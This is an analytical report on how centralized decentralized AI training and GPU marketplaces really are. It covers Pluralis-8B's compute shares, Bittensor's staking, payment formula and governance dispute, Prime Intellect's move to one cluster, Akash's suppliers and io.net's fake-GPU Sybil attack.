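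Agora, the system behind the run, divides the model into seven slices. Programs called trainers pass a piece of text through the slices in order, then send corrections back in reverse order. Pluralis ran the first and last slices only on its own machines. It also put four of its nodes in each of the five middle slices, the only ones outsiders could join.

The nodes within a slice also had to keep their copies of the parameters similar, so 5 per cent of the parameters were averaged every 20 steps, a different 5 per cent each time. Outsiders sent in their values, but only Pluralis's nodes calculated the averages and sent them back. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that "this run was not decentralized".

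They also write that no single party ever has the full weights, but Pluralis must have had them, because it had machines in every slice and saved the checkpoints. The outsiders could not have assembled the model even by pooling everything on their machines, because none of them hosted the first or last slice. Only Pluralis could publish the finished model or withhold it.

### Pluralis's own share of the compute

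Pluralis alone ran the first and last slices, which held about 30 per cent of the hardware, measured by rated GPU speed, in steps 20,000 to 30,000. For those steps, Avraham and colleagues list 4,030 teraflops (trillions of operations per second) in the first slice, 8,061 in the last and 39,749 in the whole run.

The rest of Pluralis's share depends on its 20 nodes in the middle slices, whose GPUs Avraham and colleagues don't identify. The company's eight nodes in the first slice and 16 in the last work out at 504 teraflops each, which matches the rating of one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000. If the 20 middle nodes had the same card, Pluralis owned or rented 56 per cent of the total compute. If they had the slower L40S, at 362 teraflops, its share was 49 per cent.

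The higher estimate fits the rest of the data better. It implies that the 60 outside nodes averaged about 293 teraflops, while the lower estimate implies 340. In late May, about half of the outside nodes were gaming cards that Nvidia rates at roughly 165 teraflops (RTX 4090) or 210 (RTX 5090). The whole mix, including the faster cards, averages about 300.

Rated speed also understates Pluralis's contribution, because its machines in the first and last slices spent less time waiting. They used 36 to 39 per cent of their rated speed for useful calculation, compared with about 20 per cent in the middle slices. Adjusted for this difference, the first and last slices did about 44 per cent of the useful work. If Pluralis's nodes in the middle slices did no more than the average node there, the company did about 58 per cent of the useful work overall.

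These estimates cover one part of the run, and Avraham and colleagues don't give a total for Pluralis. The company supplied all of the compute for the first 5,000 steps and probably more than half overall, so the hardware coefficient is probably 1.

### Gaming cards in servers

Avraham and colleagues describe the outside nodes as mostly consumer GPUs on internet connections, but many of these GPUs were probably in servers rather than home computers. The median machine had 504 gigabytes of system memory, many times more than a typical gaming computer, and some had as much as 2 terabytes. The operators may have rented these servers. If several operators rented from the same hosting company, a list of operators would not show it.

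The mix of cards also changed quickly:

| GPU | Memory | Share of outside nodes, late May | Share, late June |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 24 GB | 32% | 9% |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 17% | 31% |
| L40S | 48 GB | 29% | 35% |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 96 GB | 17% | 23% |

Larger cards replaced smaller ones within about a month, while the number of nodes hardly changed. In a fleet of 60, the number of RTX 4090s fell only from about 19 to five, so a few owners' decisions could explain the drop. Projecting this trend over several years would be a mistake.

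How long nodes stayed online, however, also suggests that servers had an advantage. The L40S, which Nvidia sells for data centres, accounted for 22 per cent of all outside nodes that ever joined but about a third of those online at any one time, so its operators evidently stayed longer than average. The two gaming cards accounted for 55 per cent of all nodes but only 40 per cent of those online by late June.

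Connection quality may be part of the reason. Among nodes with a network delay below 20 milliseconds, 51 per cent had an L40S, compared with none of those above 60 milliseconds. Nodes with long delays also processed about 40 per cent fewer batches than those with short ones, partly because their cards were slower. The rule that removed nodes after repeated averaging failures could therefore indirectly favour data centres.

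### A mass departure near step 40,000

Near step 40,000, many outside nodes left the Pluralis-8B run at once. The model's prediction error became less stable but recovered within a few thousand steps (a few days at most, at about 50 seconds a step) without anyone having to intervene. Training had also slowed around step 38,000, after one middle slice lost a large amount of compute. That slowdown may have been part of the same event.

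Avraham and colleagues suggest that the nodes may have left because an operator withdrew, a hosting company had an outage or a network failed. Any of these would mean that the nodes shared an owner, a host or a connection. Solana's validators had the same weakness when Teraswitch lost its connections, but the cause of that failure soon became public. For Pluralis-8B, the departure is the best available evidence that the outside nodes were less independent than one would assume from their number.

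The run held up better than INTELLECT-1 did when it lost a third of its nodes. Pluralis had deliberately given the middle slices more compute than they needed, and its own four nodes in each slice kept a working copy of the parameters. The operator's large share of the hardware therefore made the run less decentralized but more reliable. A network without such an operator would have to pay somebody else to keep spare machines ready.

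### Limits that the operators chose

Some of the central control in these runs was a matter of convenience or caution. Participants could join Covenant-72B without approval, so approval isn't essential when every node has a full copy of the model. INTELLECT-1 paused for 30 to 60 minutes whenever a new node joined, so frequent changes would have slowed training. Jaghouar and colleagues had successfully tested a way to add nodes without a pause, but they chose not to use it because it caused small disturbances.

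For INTELLECT-2, Jaghouar and colleagues considered letting nodes pass new versions of the model directly to each other, but chose relay servers because direct connections would have revealed participants' internet addresses to strangers and exposed them to attack. They planned to replace the central orchestrator with a peer-to-peer system later. There are known ways to remove the need for both the relay servers and the central orchestrator, but they take work and the operator has little reason to hurry.

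Pluralis could also have let outsiders host more of its model. A new way of storing the parameters made the first slice almost as light as a middle one, and Avraham and colleagues say outsiders could host it in future. The last slice needs more compute, but the Authorizer can assign powerful machines to demanding slices.

### Limits that the methods need

Covenant AI could have accepted older GPUs by allowing more time for each round, but the memory requirement would have been harder to remove because every node had to train the whole model.

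Pluralis based its requirement of 200 megabits per second on tests with simulated contributors. At that speed, fewer than 15 per cent of averaging rounds failed to complete fully, and the failure rate was higher on slower connections. The company limited delays to 80 milliseconds because longer ones slowed training. Better compression might lower the bandwidth requirement, but it would do little to reduce delays caused by distance.

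The limit of 60 outsiders is partly a choice. Counting Pluralis's own machines, the limit allowed 16 nodes in each middle slice, the number Avraham and colleagues had used in smaller experiments. There, learning slowed markedly when fewer than about 85 per cent of the expected nodes completed the averaging. Such failures are more likely in a larger group, so some limit is probably necessary, but no published test shows that it has to be 60.

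Central averaging is similar. If a node leaves while calculating an average, the node's portion of the parameters stays out of sync on every machine in that slice. The job therefore needs dependable machines with good connections. Several companies could provide them, which would raise the coefficient above 1, but it would be difficult to give the job to just anyone who joined.

Pluralis chose to bar data-centre GPUs other than the L40S, to test Agora on small machines and show that it didn't depend on large ones. This restriction affects the count of owners more than any other. Avraham and colleagues say that nothing in the system prevents it from using more powerful hardware. By Nvidia's figures, a server with eight B200s, the minimum for one node in Covenant-72B, provides about 18,000 teraflops, roughly as much as all 60 outside nodes in Pluralis-8B combined. One company could have rented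 such a server for $50 an hour.

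## Who holds power in Bittensor

The providers in Covenant-72B could join without approval, but validators' scores determined how many Bittensor tokens they earned. Each validator's scores count in proportion to its stake. A few people also hold keys that can change the payment rules for the whole network, and there was a public dispute over their power when Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026.

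### From scores to pay

Bittensor is a blockchain with up to 128 subnets, each a separate market for one kind of AI work, such as training a model or answering queries. A subnet's owner sets the task and the scoring method. Miners, who are AI providers rather than Bitcoin-style miners, do the work, and validators score it. Other token holders can delegate their stake to validators.

About every 72 minutes, the software turns the scores into payments. Bittensor's *Emissions* describes the procedure:

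1. The software scales each validator's scores so that they add up to 1.
2. For each miner, it finds the highest score that validators with at least half of the stake support. This is the stake-weighted median, and it acts as a ceiling.
3. It cuts any higher score down to the ceiling.
4. It multiplies each remaining score by the validator's stake and adds up the results. A miner's share of the grand total is its share of the miners' pay.

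Miner j's total is Rⱼ = Σᵢ sᵢ · min(wᵢⱼ, cⱼ), where sᵢ is validator i's stake, wᵢⱼ is the score validator i gives miner j, and cⱼ is the ceiling on that miner's scores.

The table uses Bittensor's own example, with three validators and three miners. The last row recalculates the pay if A has 60 per cent of the stake, B has 25 and C has 15.

| | Stake | Miner 1 | Miner 2 | Miner 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
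| Scores from A | 40 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Scores from B | 35 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Scores from C | 25 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Ceiling | | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Share of pay | | 26.1% | 41.0% | 32.8% |
| Share of pay if A has 60% of the stake | | 52.5% | 35.2% | 12.3% |

A scores miner 1 much higher than B and C do. If A holds 40 per cent of the stake, it can't push the ceiling above 0.20, so any part of its score above that has no effect. If A holds 60 per cent, its own scores become the ceiling for every miner, and B and C can only lower the totals.

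A majority validator could go further by giving its own miner a score of 1 and every other miner 0, so that its miner receives all of the miners' pay. This would probably ruin the subnet's token, which gives the validator a good reason not to do it, but that reason is weaker if most of its stake belongs to delegators.

Stake matters even when it is less than half the total. By default, only the 128 accounts with the most stake in a subnet can act as validators, which score miners, and each needs a stake worth at least 1,000 tokens. Validators earn more by backing miners that the majority also rates highly. The formula pays extra to those who spot a good miner early, but a small validator that disagrees with the large ones loses income until they agree with it, even if it is right, so copying their scores is safer and takes less work.

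By default, miners get 41 per cent of the tokens a subnet creates for its participants, validators and their delegators get another 41 per cent, and the subnet's owner gets 18 per cent.

### Stake and rewards up to February 2025

In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) collected 6.7 million daily records, covering 121,567 wallets, from all 64 subnets that were active between March 2023 and February 2025. In the median subnet, the top 1 per cent of wallets held 90 per cent of the stake. They held less than half in only three subnets.

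Both researchers work for FLock.io, another decentralized AI project, so they have a commercial reason to criticize Bittensor. But the records they used are public, and the concentration is too large to be explained by a biased choice of subnets.

The percentages make the danger hard to judge. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (Maymin, 2026) gives the limit as 256 participants per subnet, but some subnets in Lui and Sun's data have 10,000 to 20,000 wallets. Those totals must include many wallets that had already left. One per cent of 10,000 wallets is 100, which would be a large number to conspire.

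The HHI is less sensitive to tiny accounts. Its median across subnets was 886, about what it would be if 11 wallets held equal stakes. By this measure, the typical subnet was less concentrated than Bitcoin's mining pools, which scored 1,621 in October 2026. But if the calculation spread the stake over wallets that were never active at the same time, the HHI at any one moment was higher.

One owner can also control several wallets, which makes ownership look more dispersed than it is. FlowSniper Research's *The Coordination Map*, an unsigned study from June 2026, looked for wallets that repeatedly moved stake within the same short periods, after allowing for how active each wallet was. It found 420 clusters. Most were crowds leaving a falling subnet together, but in one group of seven, the two central wallets made 14,311 transfers, 96 per cent of them within about a minute of each other. A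 single operator or script very likely ran both. Sixty-one such wallets, out of 74,067, made 10.9 per cent of all transfers of this type, though this doesn't show how much stake they held. Delegation causes the opposite error, because one validator's stake may belong to thousands of people.

Lui and Sun also found that miners' rewards followed stake more closely than performance. Within subnets, miners' rewards typically had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.8 with stake and 0.1 to 0.3 with performance. For validators, the correlations were 0.8 to 0.95 with stake and about 0.5 with performance.

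The finding about validators reflects Bittensor's design, which pays them largely by stake. The finding about miners is much weaker. The formula for a miner's pay doesn't include its own stake, so miners may have more stake because they are paid well and keep their earnings staked. The performance measure is also poor. It is a "trust" score, equal to a miner's total after clipping divided by its total before. This measures how far validators agreed, so a miner that they all consider mediocre gets perfect trust and low pay. Bittensor has since stopped calculating the score.

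Larger and older subnets were less concentrated. The HHI correlated at −0.67 with the number of wallets and −0.59 with a subnet's age, and it levelled off near 800 after about six months. Lui and Sun conclude that growth and maturity drive decentralization. They may be right, but subnets that attract wide interest probably also survive longer, which could explain the correlation with age. In some of the largest subnets, under 1 per cent of wallets were still enough for a majority. The trend is nevertheless more encouraging than Solana's, where small validators left.

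### Subnet tokens replace the committee

People can stake TAO, Bittensor's main token, on the "root" network without choosing a subnet. Until February 2025, the 64 largest validators on the root network voted on how to divide new TAO among the subnets. Each vote was weighted by the validator's stake, so a much smaller group could decide the result.

On 13 February 2025, an upgrade called Dynamic TAO gave each subnet its own token, alpha, and a pool containing both alpha and TAO. Anyone can stake in a subnet by putting TAO into its pool and taking alpha out. The software sets the price of alpha so that the product of the two amounts stays constant. If a pool has 1,000 TAO and 10,000 alpha, each alpha is priced at 0.1 TAO. A buyer who adds 100 TAO leaves 1,100 TAO and 9,091 alpha in the pool, so the price rises to 0.121 TAO. At first, each subnet's share of new TAO was proportional to the price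 of its alpha.

The upgrade opened the decision to anyone with money, but people with more money still have more influence. Maymin, who co-owns a Bittensor project, points out that subnets that attract capital receive more emissions, which attract more capital. The formula averages the price over time, so a brief burst of buying has little effect, but a patient large holder can still change a small subnet's income.

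Root validators also kept some of their influence. A validator's voting weight in a subnet is now its alpha plus 0.18 times its TAO on root. In an August 2026 snapshot, root held 5.41 million TAO, which counts as 974,000 alpha. On Targon, an older subnet with 5.91 million alpha, that would be 14 per cent of the voting weight if all the alpha is staked and all the root validators take part. On the same assumptions, root has a majority in any subnet with fewer than 974,000 alpha. A new subnet creates one to two alpha per block, so it would take roughly two to four and a half months to reach that amount.

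### Concentration since the change

Most TAO holders have stayed on root. Gaspar reports in *State of Bittensor* that 49.6 per cent of TAO was on root on 1 May 2026 and only 21.3 per cent was in subnets. The exchange Kraken was the second-largest root validator. Gaspar works for the crypto firm FalconX and owns a data service that would benefit from more interest in Bittensor, so the less flattering figures are more believable. In many subnets, the top 20 to 50 holders have most of the circulating tokens, so the Nakamoto coefficient for ownership there is at most 50 and probably often much lower.

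Large investors bought into Bittensor early. Fortune (2024) reported that Polychain, Digital Currency Group and dao5 had bought hundreds of millions of dollars of TAO. Digital Currency Group also backs the Bitcoin pool Foundry and has a subsidiary called Yuma. Yuma has more than $200 million staked on Bittensor, according to *Yuma hits $200m staked on Bittensor as AI-crypto rails draw enterprise*, a Disrupts article drafted by AI from a company announcement. That would be about a seventh of all staked TAO at July's price.

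Bittensor's developers also consider root too concentrated. Bittensor's *Root Reborn* (2026) explains that "stake gravitates to size, and size compounds". The upgrade it introduced in July let new validators join root for a fee, without stake, and began turning stakers' rewards into funds that validators manage. The aim is for validators to compete on returns. But when root is full, the validator with the least stake still loses its place.

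Another July upgrade deliberately made payments to subnets less equal. The new rule multiplies each subnet's share of total demand, s, by s³/(s³ + θ³), where θ is a cut-off near the 32nd-ranked subnet, and then rescales the results. According to Bittensor's *The V440 Upgrade* (2026), this raised the top eight subnets' share of emissions from 32.8 to 52.7 per cent in a test on live data. The change was meant to stop paying people to hold idle subnets, which is reasonable, but it also means that fewer projects share the money.

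In April 2026, 67 of Bittensor's 128 subnets withheld at least 99 per cent of miners' pay. Validators can do this by giving their scores to the subnet owner's account, which makes the software burn or recycle the tokens. Gaspar attributes the practice partly to a rule, in force from November 2025, that based a subnet's emissions on how much TAO flowed into it. Miners who sell their earnings cause outflows, so paying them less could bring a subnet more TAO. Since July, the emissions formula has penalized withholding.

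### Covenant AI's exit

Covenant AI ran three subnets: Templar, where it trained Covenant-72B; Basilica, which supplied compute; and Grail, which refined finished models. On 9 April 2026, its founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor. Dare wrote that the network's promise that no single entity controls it "is a lie". The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) quotes the statement at length. Dare accused Jacob Steeves, Bittensor's co-founder, of controlling the keys to network upgrades and of punishing Covenant AI by suspending emissions to its subnets, taking away moderation rights in its chat channels, declaring its infrastructure obsolete, and timing token sales to apply pressure.

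Steeves replied the next day. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) gives the main points:

- Steeves could not suspend emissions, and had only sold some of the subnets' tokens because the subnets weren't running and were withholding nearly all miners' pay.
- The sales came to less than 1 per cent of what Steeves had invested in Dare's teams.
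- Steeves had briefly stopped Dare from deleting critical posts, then restored the ability.
- Steeves did not know what the charge about infrastructure meant.

Steeves did not answer the charge of controlling the upgrade keys.

Dare's conduct also drew criticism. TAO Daily, a news site that covers the network, reported in *The Bittensor Schism* that Dare sold subnet tokens for about 37,000 TAO, or $10 million, within hours of the announcement. The three subnets' tokens fell by as much as 40 per cent almost immediately, and TAO dropped from $338 to $285 in two hours. Another subnet owner said that Steeves had built the first versions of Templar and Grail and had given Dare the Templar owner's key for free. The sale is a reason to doubt Dare's motives, but it is irrelevant to who holds the keys.

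Dare's account that emissions were suspended and Steeves's account of ordinary trading could both be largely true. Under the inflow rule then in force, selling a subnet's tokens reduced its emissions, so someone who had funded all three subnets could cut their income by selling, without any special privilege. It is not clear how much of the fall in emissions those sales caused.

### Who can change the rules

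Steeves's denial covers only what one token holder can do. Three keyholders, known as the Triumvirate, hold a power called sudo, which is needed to change the network's code. According to Bittensor's *Governance*, all three keys belong to the Opentensor Foundation, which created the network. Together, the keyholders could stop a subnet's emissions by changing the software, although there is no evidence that they did this to Covenant AI.

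The Nakamoto coefficient for rule changes is at most 3 if an auditor treats the keyholders as independent, and 1 if the auditor groups accounts by owner, as for Binance's three validators. Bittensor's own roadmap states that the Foundation "has maintained careful operational control since its inception" and lists control over blockchain validation, sudo and governance as powers still to be handed over. A version of the roadmap from the month Dare left called the arrangement "this centralized model".

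The more damaging claim is that one person effectively controls all three keys. On the day of Dare's announcement, an anonymous site called Tao Papers published what it presented as leaked documents and an analysis of the blockchain. According to Unchained, the site claims that Steeves's infrastructure proposed, signed first and deployed 38 of 41 upgrades between 2023 and 2026, and that the other two keyholders added their signatures within minutes, without public discussion.

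Anyone can verify the order and timing of signatures on the blockchain, but not who ran the machines. The quick co-signatures suggest that the other two keyholders rarely acted as a check, unless they had reviewed the code privately beforehand. The signing order is weaker evidence, because a lead developer might well sign most upgrades first.

According to Bittensor's 2025 documentation, the Triumvirate could carry out a proposal only after a majority of the Senate, a body of up to 12 members, had approved it. Developers had removed this formal check by mid-2026, and the Senate's replacement was not ready.

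| System | Who proposes a change | Who must approve it | Who else can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate (2025 documentation) | The Triumvirate | A majority of up to 12 senators | Nobody |
| In use in August 2026 | The developers' automated release system | The Triumvirate | Nobody |
| Planned | One of up to 20 appointed proposers | Two of the three Triumvirate members | A majority of up to 32 large validators and subnet owners |

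The automated release system makes upgrades easier to inspect. In an August release note, *Runtime 452 (proposed)*, RaoFoundation invites people to rebuild the software from the published code and check that it matches what the keyholders are signing. Outsiders can see what is about to change, but they have no vote on it.

### After the dispute

Steeves predicted that the three abandoned subnets would become the first to run "headless", without a controlling team, and proposed letting token holders choose new managers. TAO Daily said the subnets faced an uncertain transition. Templar, one of the three, had been the third-largest subnet by market value before the dispute. By July, none of the three was among the six subnets that *Root Reborn* named as the top payers of dividends to root.

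The dispute also led to new ownership rules. Until then, according to Learn Bittensor's *Conviction*, owners could stop managing a subnet and keep collecting their 18 per cent. TAO Daily's *Bittensor Community Presses Const on the Conviction Upgrade. Here Are His Answers* (Const is Steeves's online name) presents the new system, "conviction", as the response to Covenant AI's exit. Holders slowly build a claim to own a subnet by locking up its tokens. Under the terms that took effect in July, described in *The V431 Upgrade* (Arbos, 2026), ownership passed to the account with the largest claim once the subnet was a year old and all the claims together exceeded 10 per cent of its tokens.

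In August, Bittensor's *Conviction Normalization* (2026) raised the threshold for taking over a subnet, so that a single account's claim must now reach 18 per cent of the eligible tokens. Someone who locks L tokens has a claim of about L(1 − e^(−t/43)) after t days. To take over within 43 days, a challenger would have to lock about 28 per cent of the tokens, or 21 per cent to do it within 86 days. The current owner's locked tokens count in full from the start. This is an improvement on permanent ownership, because investors can replace an absent owner and see when an owner is preparing to sell. But it also means that any holder with enough money to buy and lock the tokens could take over any mature subnet.

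Reform of the Triumvirate has gone more slowly. In May, Steeves promised on-chain governance by the summer and said the Foundation would then dissolve, according to TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*. Bittensor's *Governance* (2026), a documentation page from 19 June, described the new system as "live as of June 24th". Eight days before that page, however, Taostats' *Governance* (2026) said the code was unfinished and not yet on a test network. Learn Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026), updated on 3 August, says the system was still not running. None of the upgrades listed in Bittensor's *Releases* by mid-November switches it on.

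The planned system would still leave a lot of power with the Triumvirate. Two of its members could approve a proposal, which would then take effect within about two days unless a majority of the reviewers objected. If all 32 reviewer seats belonged to different people, 17 of them would have to object in that time to block it. Half of the seats would go to the accounts with the most stake and half to the owners of the highest-priced subnets, so the largest holders would be reviewing rules that affect their own income. The Triumvirate and the proposers would be appointed rather than chosen in an open election.

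Meanwhile, upgrades continue under the old system. An October release lets subnet owners change their subnet's split of emissions once a week. They can raise their own share from 18 to 33 per cent and cut the miners' share from 41 to 33.

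## GPU marketplaces and the return to data centres

Bittensor can keep paying its miners in new tokens even if nobody outside the network buys their work. A company that rents out GPUs has to attract customers, who may not care how many people own the machines.

### Prime Intellect moves to one cluster

Prime Intellect originally planned to pool surplus computing power from around the world. Rowe (2024) reported in April 2024 that it had raised $5.5 million for a platform where researchers could build open models together. INTELLECT-1 and INTELLECT-2 followed that plan, but INTELLECT-3, a 106-billion-parameter model released in November 2025, did not.

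*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes two months of training on 512 Nvidia H200 GPUs. The GPUs were spread across 64 nodes, several times as many as INTELLECT-1 had at its peak, but all the nodes were in one cluster under one operator. Training again started from a Chinese company's model, this time GLM-4.5-Air from Z.ai.

The nodes exchanged data over links of 400 gigabits per second, 2,000 times the minimum that Pluralis-8B required of outsiders. Even so, the team replaced one method of dividing up the optimizer's calculations because it congested the network. The whole cluster had to wait for its slowest node at each exchange, so the team tested the links before every run and isolated nodes with faulty parts.

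Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-3*, the post announcing the model, gives no reason for using one cluster instead of outside compute. It names synchronization and hardware failures as the main engineering challenge, but only when describing how the cluster worked. Cost was not a major obstacle to renting a cluster. At $2 per GPU-hour, the rate Akash's community fund budgeted for H200s in 2026, renting 512 GPUs for two months would cost about $1.5 million.

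Pooling would still be possible for part of the work. Senghaas and colleagues ran each text-generating node as an independent server and found that output grew in proportion to the number of nodes. They also note that the design can work across several clusters. However, Prime Intellect's blog index up to June 2026 lists no pooled project after SYNTHETIC-2, a collection of four million AI-written reasoning examples that contributors generated together in mid-2025.

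Prime Intellect now mainly sells computing services. In February 2026, it introduced Lab, a platform that lets customers train models without managing the hardware. By July, the company had more than 6,000 customers and over $100 million in annualized revenue, according to its *$130M Series A to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack*. Sacra's *Prime Intellect* attributes that revenue to GPU rentals, managed training, running finished models, and sandboxes (isolated machines on which AI systems can safely run code).

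Radical Ventures led the $130 million funding round, joined by the venture arms of Nvidia, Intel and Dell. Axios (2026) put the company's value at $1 billion. Nvidia now supplies the chips and owns part of the company, though a minority investment alone doesn't give it control.

Prime Intellect's stated reasons for this business are about who can train models, not who owns the hardware. The company argues that pretraining concentrated advanced AI in a few laboratories, and that reinforcement learning lets other companies train models on their own products if somebody supplies the infrastructure. It plans "ever-larger compute clusters" for this purpose. A customer that owns its model's weights depends less on OpenAI or Anthropic, but it still rents the machines from one company. INTELLECT-3's training was centralized, but anyone can download its weights and code.

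Palazzolo, in *Neocloud Prime Intellect Acquires Startup To Speed Up Inference*, calls Prime Intellect a neocloud, a cloud company that specializes in renting out GPUs. Nanos, Nishball and Patel report in *Prime Intellect* that some of the company's large customers run clusters of about 1,000 GPUs outside its public marketplace. Counting the marketplace's listings would therefore miss some of the largest rentals.

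### Who supplies Akash

Akash shows how a marketplace can come to rely on a few professional suppliers. Its developer, Overclock Labs, uses a community fund to rent GPUs from hosting companies and then offers them on the marketplace. The fund's budgets cover the full contract, usually a year, whether or not customers use the machines.

The first round, approved in February 2024, brought in 328 GPUs. Akash Network (2024) reports that six professional companies supplied them, so four or fewer of them supplied more than half of the GPUs. The second round contracted 808 GPUs for $10.3 million, according to figures in Akash Network's *Provider Incentive Pilot 3*.

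Overclock proposed setting aside 5 to 10 per cent of the second round's budget for smaller community providers. Someone with a gaming computer at home could not qualify, because providers needed space in a data centre, a node with at least eight GPUs, 99.741 per cent uptime and someone on call day and night.

When the contracts began to expire, Akash Network's *PIP3.5* requested $1.67 million to keep 120 GPUs for another year and warned that the network would otherwise lose them. Many other GPUs had already left, as the table shows. The quarterly figures come from TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value*, which summarizes a report by the research firm Messari. The 2025 row is calculated from the percentage changes in TokenPost's article. The June row comes from indiebuidl's *Akash Network AKT* (2026), a personal blog that took the numbers from Akash's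 console.

| Period | Active providers | GPUs listed | GPUs in use | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2025, average | 63 | about 786 | about 197 | 25% |
| First quarter of 2026, average | 58 | 334 | 84 | 25% |
| 23 June 2026 | 61 | 249 | 119 | 48% |

Akash lost about two thirds of its GPUs in roughly half a year, but the number of providers fell by only two, so the provider count alone would not have shown the loss.

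TokenPost reports utilization of 33.7 per cent for early 2026, but it seems to have divided the number of GPUs in use by the number of idle ones. Akash's own figures are 56 to 62 per cent for four GPU models in the year to November 2025. They cover GPUs under Overclock's contracts, and Overclock published them while asking for money to renew some of those contracts.

If all 120 renewed GPUs were online in June, Overclock had arranged 48 per cent of the marketplace's capacity. Akash Network's *PIP Spot and Reservation Revenue Share Proposal* (2026) puts these GPUs' utilization at 72 per cent in May. At that rate, they would account for about 87 of the 119 GPUs in use, or nearly three quarters. Overclock decides which owners get a guaranteed income, though it doesn't own the hardware itself.

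Customers have only recently begun to cover the cost. The 120 GPUs cost the fund about $4,570 a day. Akash's daily revenue was half that in February 2026, at $2,297, and $4,950 in May. The fund also depends on the price of Akash's token, AKT. After the price fell, an earlier budget of $1.05 million for newer B200 GPUs had only $638,000 left, and Overclock moved the money to the renewals. (It also said that B200s were expensive and hard to get.)

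Akash's published totals don't show how much capacity or revenue the largest owner has, or how much of the hardware sits in data centres. TokenPost says only that supply has historically leaned towards data-centre operators. An auditor could estimate each owner's revenue by adding up the lease payments on Akash's blockchain for each provider address, then using Overclock's supply contracts to group the addresses by owner. The machines' IP addresses would help identify the hosting companies.

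### How io.net came to list GPUs that didn't exist

Akash's first round was meant to include an open pool, which would have shared rewards among everyone who offered suitable GPUs. In late 2024, Overclock proposed delaying the pool until there was a reliable way to verify the hardware. Another marketplace, io.net, had run into problems with unverified hardware a few months earlier.

In April 2024, io.net was rewarding people who connected GPUs and preparing to launch its own token. People then tried to connect about 1.8 million fake GPUs, according to chief executive Ahmad Shadid's account in The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*. Their methods included selling virtual GPUs and using leaked user IDs to make fake nodes appear on io.net's public listing, according to Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping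 for airdrop*.

One user, Martin Shkreli, had already found four different counts of the network's GPUs, Chainspot reported. He found 7,648 when he tried to rent them, 11,107 when he counted the public listing by hand, and two other totals of 69,415 and 564,306. The highest count was about 74 times the number a customer could apparently rent. An io.net executive hinted that Shkreli had a personal motive for the criticism, but Shadid himself confirmed that people had been faking GPUs.

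Io.net had already begun sending heavy jobs to suspicious machines and banning those that couldn't finish them, according to IO Content Hub's *Token and Reward Related News*. After the Sybil attack, it changed its dashboard to show connected GPUs separately from those that had passed a computing test, according to Cryptonews' *Io.net CEO Details Recent Sybil Attack and New Security Measures*.

A test like this can show that a GPU exists, but not who owns it. One company with 5,000 real GPUs registered under 5,000 accounts would pass every time. To catch one GPU registered as ten, the network has to test all ten registrations at the same moment. A genuine GPU may never do any paid work, particularly if its owner joined only for the token rewards.

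By early 2026, io.net was claiming more than 300,000 verified GPUs, according to TXID News, which calls its utilization figures opaque. The article isn't a strong source. It gives Akash about 18,000 active leases, while Messari's average was 583. Neither the claim nor the old dashboard figures reveal the largest provider's share. For that, io.net would have to release paid GPU-hours for each payout account, along with enough information to group the accounts by owner and hosting company. (Render, another well-known marketplace, has focused on graphics rather than AI. The same kinds of records would be necessary to judge it.)

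### What customers ask for

The research firm SemiAnalysis interviewed more than 140 customers of GPU clouds and rated 84 providers. Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025), in *ClusterMAX™ 2.0*, list what it looked for, including:

- an independent security audit, such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001
- a guarantee that each node will be up 99.9 per cent of the time
- support staff who respond within 15 minutes at any hour
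- fast links between nodes, and experience of running large clusters

Some customers refuse even a provider in the third of the five tiers, however cheap it is. Low costs therefore don't help a small provider that customers won't consider, whereas in the cost model used earlier for mining, a provider with low costs can always win some share.

The uptime guarantee is especially important for training. Suppose a job needs 64 nodes at once, as INTELLECT-3 did, and the nodes fail independently. If each node is up 99.9 per cent of the time, all 64 are up together 94 per cent of the time. This falls to 85 per cent at the 99.741 per cent uptime that Akash asked of community providers, and to 53 per cent at 99 per cent uptime. A decentralized run can be designed to continue when nodes drop out, but most customers want to use ordinary training software.

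Security audits favour large providers because they examine a company's procedures, and the work doesn't shrink in proportion to the number of GPUs. A marketplace's suppliers may also not have passed an audit. SemiAnalysis marked down some providers in its first ratings partly for this reason, according to Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis*. SemiAnalysis also found in those ratings that large companies mainly rented from hyperscalers and CoreWeave, and rarely from newer neoclouds.

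A customer who needs many GPUs in one place has a different problem. Nexithon Technologies' *Hyperbolic's $30M Bet That GPU Capacity Becomes a Traded Market* (2026) gives the example of a team that wants 128 H100s for six weeks. The team has to negotiate with several clouds, each with different hardware and minimum terms, and may pay for capacity it doesn't use. Sixteen owners with eight GPUs each have enough hardware, but they lack the fast links needed to combine it into one cluster. Akash Network acknowledges that it couldn't host such jobs until providers had these links, and that customers had no trustworthy way to judge a provider's quality.

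In *GPU Cloud Reviews*, SemiAnalysis puts the marketplaces Vast.ai and Runpod in the lowest tier it recommends, together with Prime Intellect. It puts Akash, Salad and Hyperbolic below that tier. Size doesn't guarantee a good rating, since Hetzner and OVH, two of the largest hosts of Ethereum nodes, are also below that tier.

In *Akash Network*, Nanos, Nishball and Patel describe trying to rent a GPU on Akash in 2025. They found no H100s or H200s available, then asked for an RTX 4090, a gaming card, and gave up after a few hours without a bid. By Akash's own figures, 44 per cent of its contracted RTX 4090s were idle on average that year. One failed attempt doesn't prove that no RTX 4090 was available, but it suggests that customers can't always rent the GPUs that are listed.

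Customers also want someone to hold responsible when a machine fails. When SemiAnalysis's reviewers rented a machine in Czechia through Vast.ai, they had to look up its IP address to guess who was hosting it. Under its 2026 fee proposal, Overclock would keep 10 per cent of the revenue from ordinary rentals and 30 per cent from reserved capacity. Half of the extra 20 percentage points would pay the company for finding customers, and half for the risk of guaranteeing the service.

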